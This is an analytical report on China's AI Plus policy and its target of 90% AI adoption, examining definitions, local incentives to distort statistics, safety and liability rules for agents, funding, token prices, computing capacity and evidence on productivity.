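These tools address some of the obstacles that smaller firms face. Economic Daily reported in December 2026 that such firms still struggle to find the will and courage to invest, to keep investing and to earn a return. Li Shupin, the researcher at an MIIT institute, wants the government to lower the cost of entry, ease firms' worries about failure, provide longer-term money and ensure they get a fair return. The return is the hardest to provide. If the castings company's customers already accept its quality, for example, finding more cracks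 may not earn it more.

### The NDRC's scheme of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC set out how the planners would extend AI Plus during the five-year plan. The scheme works through what Wang called points, lines and planes, as Yicai reported:

| Level | What officials work on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Single applications | Mining, work at height, disaster relief |
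| Lines | Industries | Pilot bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare |
| Planes | General rules | More detailed plans for key industries, a guide to classifying application scenarios |

For single applications, the NDRC gives priority to work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, complicated or difficult. This is a sensible start because a robot is worth sending into a gas-filled mine even if it costs more than a miner, and few people would object to losing that part of the job. However, these jobs are a small part of the economy, so adopting AI in them would barely change a national adoption rate.

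At the industry level, one pilot base could train and test a model that 50 mines could use to recognise loose rock. Each mine has little reason to pay for this work alone.

The guide to classifying scenarios could have the greatest effect on measurement. With a common list, officials could count how many listed uses each firm has adopted and compare firms in the same industry. The guide could also make the rules clearer if the NDRC classified uses by risk, but Wang didn't describe the categories or say when the guide would come out.

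Wang gave no adoption target in the remarks Yicai reported. The scheme is about where officials should focus, and each of its levels could succeed without anyone calculating a national adoption rate.

### The Opinions on new quality productive forces

The central leadership's main economic document on technology in late 2026, the Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces, omits the 90% goal. The Central Committee and the State Council published it on 9 October. "New quality productive forces" is Xi Jinping's term for growth that comes from innovation rather than just from more labour and capital. The Opinions treat a large rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, as the main sign of such growth.

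Item 10 calls for AI Plus to be "fully" implemented, as chapter 13 of the Outline does. It also calls for wider use of intelligent terminals, such as connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots, and for more pilot bases suited to local conditions. It gives no percentage for 2027 or 2030 and doesn't mention AI agents, although the State Council's 90% target covered both agents and terminals.

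The omission isn't strong evidence that the leadership has abandoned the target. The Opinions contain hardly any numerical goals, so an AI adoption rate would have been unusual. They also don't cancel or revise the earlier AI Plus document. But they carry more political weight, because the Central Committee and the State Council issued them jointly, while the State Council issued the AI Plus document alone. The Party and the government have now endorsed AI Plus in two major texts in 2026 without repeating the 90% target.

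The Opinions end with unusually direct warnings. Local governments must not chase size or create bubbles, and must not misuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces. The leadership threatens to hold officials seriously accountable if they cause major losses by rushing into projects or investing blindly.

China has had expensive failures of this kind. HSMC, a Wuhan chip company backed by a district government, planned to invest more than 100 billion yuan but ran out of money in 2020. An official who remembers HSMC may prefer a small AI pilot to a large computing centre, even if the centre would do more for adoption.

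### How targets can distort reporting

Chinese officials have admitted to falsifying statistics. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, acknowledged that cities and counties there had faked their fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia's government admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. The output figure covered above-scale firms, the same group MIIT uses to measure AI adoption in manufacturing.

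These cases show that local officials have invented even figures that others could check against tax receipts or electricity use, though they don't show that anyone has faked an AI adoption rate. Because the AI rate has no published definition, officials can raise it without inventing anything. A city could, for example, count a ten-year-old scheduling program as AI.

In a 2024 speech to the Politburo, Xi criticised similar relabelling by officials who claimed to promote "high-quality development" but were really putting "old wine in new bottles". The remark is good evidence that the leadership knows about the habit, but he gave no examples or numbers to show how common it is.

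Chongqing wants to have 1,000 AI companies by 2030, up from 392, and encourages districts to offer free desks and cheaper rent to one-person companies that work with AI. Its plan doesn't specify whether one-person companies count toward the 1,000. If they do, the city could reach the target by counting several hundred freelancers who have registered a business.

Local governments can add to the pressure by setting higher targets. Chongqing's goal of more than 80% adoption by 2027 is ten points above the national one. If each district added five points to be safe, district officials would have to report 85% that year, and they would have a strong incentive to choose the most generous definition of adoption available.

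Under the Outline, auditors, discipline inspectors and statistics officials should coordinate their oversight, and the government must publish its progress on the plan. The legislature can also ask questions. In June 2025 a deputy head of the NDRC reported to its Standing Committee on the development of new quality productive forces, according to NPC Observer's *State Council's June 2025 Report* (2025). A similar report on AI Plus would let legislators ask what the 90% is a percentage of.

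The Party also tries to change officials' attitudes by promoting a "correct view of political achievements", which means seeking lasting results for the public instead of impressive projects. The campaign reaches Party branches within universities. 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2026年4月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), study material for branches in a school of the Beijing Institute of Technology, places Xi's text on the subject before the Outline. It is unclear whether such reading changes what officials report.

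These checks work better for spending than for adoption rates. An auditor can find out whether a firm spent its computing voucher on computing, but could not prove a city's claim of 90% adoption wrong without a formula for calculating the rate.

### Safety rules and AI agents

Chapter 14 of the Outline covers the limits on AI. It calls for stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security, risk management throughout an AI system's life, and better monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These are plans for future rules, and the chapter gives no deadlines for them.

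To follow these steps, a delivery company that launches a booking agent for the public could register the algorithm, describe what it does, and test whether the agent produces illegal content or leaks addresses. After the launch, the company would keep checking the agent, including after every major update. It would also have a plan for switching the agent off and warning customers if parcels start going to the wrong people.

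Some of these duties already exist. Since 2022, companies that offer AI services to the public have had to file with an official algorithm registry, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. China's 2023 measures on generative AI added requirements but exempt organisations that don't offer the technology to the public. The castings company could therefore use a language model to write its inspection reports without filing anything, although general laws on data and workplace safety would still apply.

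The Outline only promises to "explore" how to divide rights and liabilities among developers, operators and users. If the delivery company's agent books 1,000 vans instead of ten, it may be unclear whether the company, the model's developer or the customer should pay. This uncertainty probably holds back adoption, especially among small firms that couldn't absorb such a loss. A national AI law could settle the question of liability, but in May 2026 the government was still studying one.

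Chapter 14 doesn't mention agents specifically. An agent offered to the public falls under the general rules, and banks face additional ones. Chongqing's plan goes a little further, though its proposals aren't yet rules that companies can follow. The city wants to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, build a platform that tests and certifies agents, and create a "circuit breaker" that can stop AI systems in an emergency.

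The heads of two Chinese cybersecurity companies have called for caution. Qi Xiangdong of Qi An Xin told the South China Morning Post that agents pose greater security risks because they act on their own. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, warned in Economic Daily that agents can find software flaws quickly, cheaply and in bulk, and said that people must keep the final decision and the power to intervene. Both companies sell protection against these threats, but AI agents from American developers did break into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

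### Measures on job losses

The government wants AI to create jobs as well as replace some of the work that people do now. The State Council calls for AI training and assessments of the risk to employment, and it wants innovation funds to go to areas that could create many jobs. It prefers to see agents used in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs, and the NDRC later chose jobs of this kind, mining and work at height.

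Chongqing has the more concrete measures. It plans a system that predicts unemployment risks and triggers help for the workers affected. It also offers loans, subsidies and premises to support new kinds of AI work, such as preparing data. How well the prediction system works will depend on how early the warning comes. A call-centre worker with six months' warning has time to retrain, but without it would mostly need unemployment benefits.

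These policies don't stop an employer from replacing people with AI, but labour law can make it expensive. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand. His employer switched to AI and dismissed him, arguing that circumstances had changed too much for it to keep to his contract. The panel ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision.

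An employer in the same position would have to consider retraining the worker, offering another suitable job or negotiating a settlement. This reduces the savings for a firm that hopes to cut staff by using AI. It has much less effect on a growing firm that uses AI to avoid hiring, because there is no dismissed worker to bring a case.

### Who answers for adoption and who for safety?

At the top of a local government, the same leaders are responsible for both adoption and safety. Chongqing's plan puts both in one table, but with different labels:

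| Indicator | Target for 2030 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate for AI terminals, agents and similar applications | 90% | Anticipatory |
| Illegal content in training data | At most 5% | Binding |
| AI-generated content that passes checks | At least 90% | Binding |

Of the plan's 13 indicators, only the two on safety are binding, so on paper a Chongqing official who has to choose between safety and adoption should put safety first. But both safety indicators concern the content that goes into models and comes out of them. The table would not record harm from an agent's actions, such as ordering the wrong medicine.

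Below the leadership, the NDRC and MIIT lead on adoption nationally, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles filing and content. The division isn't strict, because the CAC also signed MIIT's manufacturing policy and took part in the May 2026 call for more agents in finance. Signing such policies lets it raise objections early, but also gives it a stake in their success.

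Chongqing tries to avoid conflicts mainly by sorting uses by risk. It plans strict entry rules and constant monitoring for high-risk uses and a more tolerant approach to low-risk ones. It may also give new products an observation period before the full rules apply. This should work well for clear cases, such as a translation app or a robot that handles explosives. Officials will have more trouble with a hospital chatbot that at first only gives directions but later starts answering questions about medicines.

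Departments that disagree must take the matter to a higher level. Chongqing has a coordination group for AI Plus, and the NDRC coordinates the initiative nationally. For new quality productive forces more broadly, officials must refer major matters to the Central Committee and the State Council. Neither the AI Plus Opinions nor the Outline contains a general rule on whether safety or adoption comes first.

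Officials also face conflicting instructions about failure. In 2025 the State Council asked for more tolerance of failed AI trials, but in October 2026 the leadership threatened to punish officials for major losses from blind investment. If a city spends 50 million yuan on an AI platform that nobody uses, its mayor will call it an honest experiment, but an inspector may call it blind investment, and the documents contain no criteria for deciding which it is.

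In such disputes over AI services offered to the public, the internet regulator has a practical advantage because it can delay or refuse a filing. It has no similar veto over a factory's internal use of AI, which is largely the firm's decision.

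## Can the target be met, and what would meeting it show?

China can probably meet the 90% target on a loose reading, such as most key industries using some AI or most new phones having AI functions. It will very likely miss the target on a strict reading, such as 90% of all firms using AI in their core work. Meeting the target on either reading would not show that Chinese workers produce more, because a firm can adopt AI and gain little from it.

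### How fast would adoption have to grow?

As an illustration, the key-scenario adoption rate for larger manufacturers was 34.2% in the first half of 2026. If that was the level at the end of June, the rate has to rise by 55.8 percentage points in four and a half years, or about 12.4 points a year, to reach 90% by the end of 2030.

Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few firms starting, many following and the last ones holding out. Economists often model this curve with odds, the number of adopters for each non-adopter. At 34.2% adoption the odds are about 0.52 (34.2 ÷ 65.8), and at 90% they are 9. To meet the target, the odds would have to grow about 17-fold in four and a half years, or about 1.9-fold each year.

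On that path, the rate would be just under 50% in mid-2027, about 57% at the end of that year, 65% in mid-2028 and 78% in mid-2029. The State Council wants its own measure of adoption to exceed 70% by the end of 2027. For the first rate to reach 70% by then, the odds of adoption would have to multiply by 2.7 a year.

The 34.2% is only an illustration, because the official target is for terminals and agents, not for AI in manufacturing activities. The same calculation works for other published figures:

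| What is counted | Latest figure | Yearly multiplication of the odds needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries", on the NDRC's unexplained measure | Over 80% | 1.2 |
| Internet users who use generative AI | About 62% | 1.5 |
| Everyone in China who uses generative AI | About 50% | 1.6 |
| Key scenarios in above-scale manufacturing | 34.2% | 1.9 |
| Manufacturers that use large models to change their business | 10.6% | 2.8 |

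Public use of generative AI in China has recently grown fast enough to meet the target. The odds that a person uses it rose by a factor of about 3.5 during 2025, and by about 1.7 between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But the slowdown could make the target harder to meet, as could the fact that a fifth of the population isn't online.

There is less reason to be confident about manufacturing. At the required pace, the key-scenario rate would have reached about 38% by the end of September 2026. Officials reported "over one third" for that quarter, which could mean 38% but would be an odd way to describe it.

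### Singer's case for failure

A week after the State Council released the AI Plus Opinions, Singer (2025), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that the policy would fall short. He took the target to cover wide parts of the economy, so his argument applies mainly to strict readings of the target.

Singer starts from Internet Plus, which he considers a success. The central government signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied money, many projects failed and some grew. China was creating an average of 238 venture capital funds a year at the time. Private investors concentrated on the coast, while state-backed funds invested inland. Singer also points to GDP growth of more than 6% a year from 2015 until the pandemic, but this is weak evidence that the policy worked, because the economy had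 grown faster before 2015.

Singer gave three reasons why the same recipe would not work for AI:

- **Scarce venture capital.** Funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, as investors worried about slow growth, regulation and geopolitics.
- **Costly adaptation.** Payment and food delivery apps already worked, so companies mainly needed money to win users. A hospital needs months or years of development to fit AI to its workflows, existing systems and legal duties.
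- **Indebted local governments.** Slow growth and debt would limit how far the state could replace private money.

### The money came back

The argument about venture capital is weaker now than when it was made. AI companies in China raised more than 300 billion yuan (US$44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). One investor complained that start-ups now quote him different prices depending on whether he signs within three days, seven days or a month.

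The AI developer DeepSeek alone raised 7.4 billion dollars in June. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, reports that DeepSeek's founder had funded the company himself for three years. He sought outside money after the American developer Anthropic previewed a model he thought would take far more data and computing power to match. Foreign competition led to a record fundraising in this case, although Singer had expected geopolitical tension to scare investors away.

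The size of the recovery is uncertain. Singer gives 4.7 billion dollars for the second quarter of 2025, while the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) puts AI investment for the whole first half of that year at only 3.67 billion. Singer's figure may cover start-ups of all kinds, or the two figures may come from databases that count deals differently. Yicai's comparison is safer because it uses one database for both years.

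More money for AI companies doesn't necessarily pay for AI in hospitals and factories. In the first half of 2025, CAICT counted about 1 billion yuan of investment in industrial AI and 1.6 billion in medical AI, together roughly a tenth of the total. The 2026 figure isn't broken down this way, but DeepSeek's round equals about a sixth of it. Singer was wrong to worry about the overall supply of capital, but he could still be right to worry about patient capital for slow, specialised projects.

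The boom might also end. One fund manager told Yicai that some of his companies were running two or three funding rounds at once, although their business had changed little. He called this a healthy bubble. In November, *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (People's Daily, 2026), a Xinhua commentary, answered warnings of a crash by citing 40% growth in China's core AI industries in 2025, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. That figure measures suppliers' business, so it doesn't show whether their customers are getting their money's worth.

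### Prices rose, and so did use

AI developers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The average Chinese price almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a summary of a CAICT report. Dobler (2026), in *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr*, gives the same 2026 average as about 1.80 euros. Typical foreign models cost about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average.

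The average hides large price swings. DeepSeek cut the price of one model by 75% in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). By August it was warning customers of an increase that could be substantial (TechNode, *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases*, 2026). Developers face a dilemma, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), because higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect profits, while lower prices attract users.

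The price increase hardly matters for simple uses. A clinic with 30 consultations a day that uses 5,000 tokens in each would pay about 2 yuan a day at the 2026 average. But a coding agent that runs all day can use 7 million tokens, according to ifeng's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), which would cost about 94 yuan at the Chinese average and 825 yuan at the foreign one. Cheap Chinese models are therefore an advantage for adopting the agents in the State Council's target, but rising prices threaten it.

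Token use is a poor measure of adoption. China processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work the models do, not how many people use them. A day's use of that coding agent takes as many tokens as 7,000 ordinary questions, so total token use could multiply without any new users.

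The total also depends on what analysts include. ifeng gives an officially monitored figure of 175 trillion tokens a day for the same month, and 500 trillion under a wider definition. Its figure for March was 140 trillion. If that figure used the official definition, growth over the spring was 25%, far less than a comparison with 500 trillion would imply.

Revenue is better evidence than token use that customers find AI useful. Huxiu reports that the developer MiniMax had annualised revenue of more than 800 million dollars in August, up from about 150 million in February, though some of its customers may be outside China. ByteDance processes 180 trillion tokens a day, on a wide definition, but earns only about 4 billion dollars a year from AI. An analyst at the research firm Gartner also warns that token use doesn't reliably show business value (Sun, 2026, *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标*).

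### Adaptation is still hard

Singer's point about adaptation has held up better. In January 2026 CAICT, which is generally enthusiastic about AI, still described adoption as "hard" and "shallow". It found that poor datasets were holding back industry models. The data it assessed from several centrally owned enterprises had repeated content, missing details and material unrelated to the business.

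One of CAICT's success stories shows how much work it can take to use AI for a single measurement on one production line. A steel company connected a large model to a hot-rolling line to predict how much the steel would spread. After several months of learning from the line's data, the model predicted the width to within two millimetres 83% of the time, an improvement of 5% that may be well worth having.

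Better models should reduce some of this cost. An agent that writes software can do part of the work of connecting AI to a hospital's records, and Chinese models got much better at coding in 2026. But an agent can't give the hospital legal permission to use patients' data, or supply records that nobody kept. Adaptation will therefore probably become much cheaper in offices and software companies before it does in clinics and older factories.

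Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, adds that organisations may be slow to change even when the technology works. She describes many government agencies and state-owned enterprises as rigid and not very skilled with technology. She also notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, which could make it harder for them to support customers through long projects.

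Another doubt concerns where China does its research. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, the translator Ben Murphy writes that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Companies, which know what customers need, often fail to turn those breakthroughs into products. He sees the Outline's attention to companies as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

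### Can the state fill the gaps?

The evidence on local debt is thinner. Arcesati also calls the local governments joining AI Plus "cash-strapped". Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments have raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering demand or the electricity supply. Spending on data centres that sit idle leaves less money for helping users such as clinics adapt their software.

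Other parts of the state still have money. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the same collection that some large banks planned to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30% in 2026. CGTN reported that the NDRC expected investment in the national computing network and "related fields" to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026. That would be about 5% of GDP, so "related fields" must include much besides AI.

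This support favours suppliers. A bank loan to a chip designer may eventually make AI cheaper for a furniture factory, but it doesn't pay for the factory's staff to learn to use AI. Singer's argument about debt is therefore plausible for local public services, which depend on local budgets, but weaker for private firms.

### Does China have enough computing power?

American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, but they matter much more for heavy use of AI than for basic use. Suppose 1.26 billion people, 90% of the population, each asked a chatbot ten questions a day at 1,000 tokens per question. They would use 12.6 trillion tokens a day, about 2.5% of the 500 trillion that China already processes. If a tenth of those people ran a coding agent all day, they would need about 880 trillion, far more than the current total.

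China's AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The country used 71.4% of its computing facilities' capacity. Chinese chips can now also handle large loads. During a public test, the developer Zhipu served more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week using only domestic chips, Huxiu reported.

Some capacity is in the wrong place or hard to share. CAICT wrote in April 2026 that incompatible hardware, slow network connections and poor matching of supply with demand were holding AI computing back. Schaefer adds that Chinese organisations use the cloud less than those in the United States, about 28% compared with roughly 60%. A state enterprise that keeps scarce AI chips in its own half-empty data centre leaves fewer for everyone else. The government can fix this problem more easily than it can speed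 up chip research, and Schaefer thinks the Outline tries to fix it.

A shortage of computing power is thus unlikely to stop China from reaching 90% access to AI, but it could well stop firms from giving agents long and complicated work, especially if developers respond by raising prices.

### Reasons to expect success

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, weaken part of Singer's argument about adaptation. A company that makes software for hospitals can adapt a capable free model and run it on a hospital's own computers. CAICT reports that downloads from Chinese model-sharing platforms rose from 580 million in December 2024 to 1.44 billion in November 2025. Many of these may be tests or repeated downloads, but developers clearly have plenty of models to work with.

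China's industrial base also lets companies spread the cost of a good tool over many machines. CAICT describes an appliance maker that built a system to choose plastic-moulding settings whenever workers switch moulds. The company uses it on 85 machines with 228 moulds. If its supplier sold the same system to other appliance makers, each would pay a fraction of the development cost. A country with fewer factories would have fewer customers to share that cost.

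State coordination has helped most where companies need permission. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, writes in the DigiChina collection that robotaxis operated in more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026 but in only six American ones, although American companies had started testing years earlier. She credits China's ability to align laws, permits and local trials once it decides that an industry is strategic. This is directly relevant to the 90% target because the State Council counts connected cars as intelligent terminals.

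Coordination can also spread mistakes. Charles Sun, another contributor, describes how procurement rules and cheaper electricity encourage firms to choose Chinese chips and software. He asks what will happen if some of the technical choices behind those subsidies are wrong. A hospital that bought a weak system because it was subsidised would count as an adopter, at least while its doctors used it.

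### What happened with 5G

An earlier target for 5G is the closest precedent, because officials set goals for both people and industry. In July 2021, MIIT and nine other departments aimed for more than 40% of people, or 560 million users, to have 5G phone service by the end of 2023. The ministry counted 805 million users at that date, about 57% of the population.

5G spread without people having to change much. They replaced their old phones, and state-owned phone companies built the network and sold 5G packages. AI phones could spread the same way. If manufacturers put AI functions into nearly every new model, most users will have an AI phone after a normal replacement cycle, even if they never look for AI.

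Getting industry to adopt 5G was harder. The 2021 plan aimed for 35% of large industrial firms to use 5G, and the current plan's target for industrial firms is about half its target for people. The planners evidently didn't expect factories to adopt 5G as quickly as phone users. AI probably has a similar gap, because factories, unlike phone buyers, have to redesign some of their work to use it.

China's broader plans have a mixed record. The United States Studies Centre considers Made in China 2025, an industrial policy launched in 2015, largely successful in electric cars, trains and renewable energy, but less so in aircraft and chips. These results show that China can build industries very quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it can spread AI adoption, because selling electric cars is different from persuading millions of firms to reorganise their work.

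### Which readings are within reach?

The likely result depends on what officials decide to count:

| Reading | Prospect by the end of 2030 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI in 90% of key industries | Very likely | The NDRC already reports over 80% |
| AI functions in 90% of new phones | Very likely | Manufacturers decide, and buyers need do nothing |
| 90% of internet users try AI at least once in six months | Likely | Use is already at about 62% and growing |
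| 90% of the whole population uses AI | Unlikely | A fifth of people are offline |
| 90% of above-scale manufacturers use some AI | Unlikely, but possible | The rate would have to climb much faster than it seems to be doing |
| 90% of all firms use AI in core work | Very unlikely | Small firms lack data, money and staff |

These are judgements rather than calculations. The one about larger manufacturers is the most uncertain, because software suppliers could quickly raise the adoption rate by adding AI to programs that tens of thousands of firms already use.

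Officials can also choose how to define adoption after seeing the data, so China is considerably more likely to announce that it has met the target than to meet it under any definition fixed in advance.

### From access to productivity

A 90% rate could describe at least four different levels of change:

| Level | Example in a furniture company | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff have an AI program on their computers | Sales or installation records |
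| Regular use | Designers use it every week | Usage logs, or a survey about recent use |
| Core processes | It plans how the saws cut each board | Checks of what depends on the program |
| Productivity | The same staff, wood and machines make more furniture | Comparison with similar companies that don't use it |

Each level is harder to reach than the one before, and a company can stop at any of them.

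Wide adoption can add less to output than narrow adoption. Suppose all firms are about the same size, and 90% of them use AI for paperwork that takes up 10% of staff time. If AI cuts that time by a fifth, it saves 1.8% of all working time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2). If only 30% of firms use AI, but for core work that takes up half of staff time, the same cut of a fifth saves 3% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2).

Spread over four years, 1.8% is less than half a percentage point a year. Even if firms turned all the saved time into extra output, the effect would be hard to see in national growth figures, which also depend on exports, construction and consumer spending. China could therefore meet its target with little visible effect on GDP. It could also gain a good deal from AI even if it missed the target.

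### Does AI make Chinese firms more productive?

Most published evidence is single cases reported by companies or officials. According to Xinhua, MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, told reporters that AI inspection was more than six times as efficient as human inspection, and that AI had shortened early research on some new drugs by 40%. CAICT reports that the appliance maker's moulding system raised a standard measure of machine performance by 30%.

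A large gain in one task, such as ICBC's faster data entry, may save a firm little overall. The figure for the property company China Jinmao is more useful because it covers the whole working day. CAICT reports that an internal AI system saves Jinmao's employees half an hour a day on average, about 6% of an eight-hour day. There is still no comparison group, and the saving raises output only if staff use the time well.

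Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of them from a large cross-border online retail platform. One of the researchers worked for Alibaba. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its service and compared randomly chosen groups with and without it. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on how much AI improved on what the platform already did. Since prices and inputs were the same in both groups, the researchers interpret the extra sales as higher productivity.

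The study's design makes it fairly convincing that AI caused the gains on that platform. The results may not apply to other Chinese firms, because an online retailer has excellent data and can add a chatbot for millions of customers at once, which a weaving mill can't do. Some of the extra sales may have come from competing shops, in which case the whole economy gained less than the platform. The parts of the service where AI had zero effect are just as informative, because they would also count as "AI adoption".

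Comparing ordinary firms with and without AI is less reliable, because well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI and would probably grow faster anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same firms for several years and comparing early adopters with similar firms that adopt later. The NBS could support such a study, since it asks larger firms about AI every year and collects data on their output and staff.

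Arcesati suggests judging AI Plus by output per worker in each industry instead of the number of robots. This is a better measure of success than an adoption rate, but output per worker also rises when a factory buys faster ordinary machines or closes its least efficient workshop. To find out what AI contributed, the NBS would have to compare firms that made similar investments and differed mainly in their use of AI.
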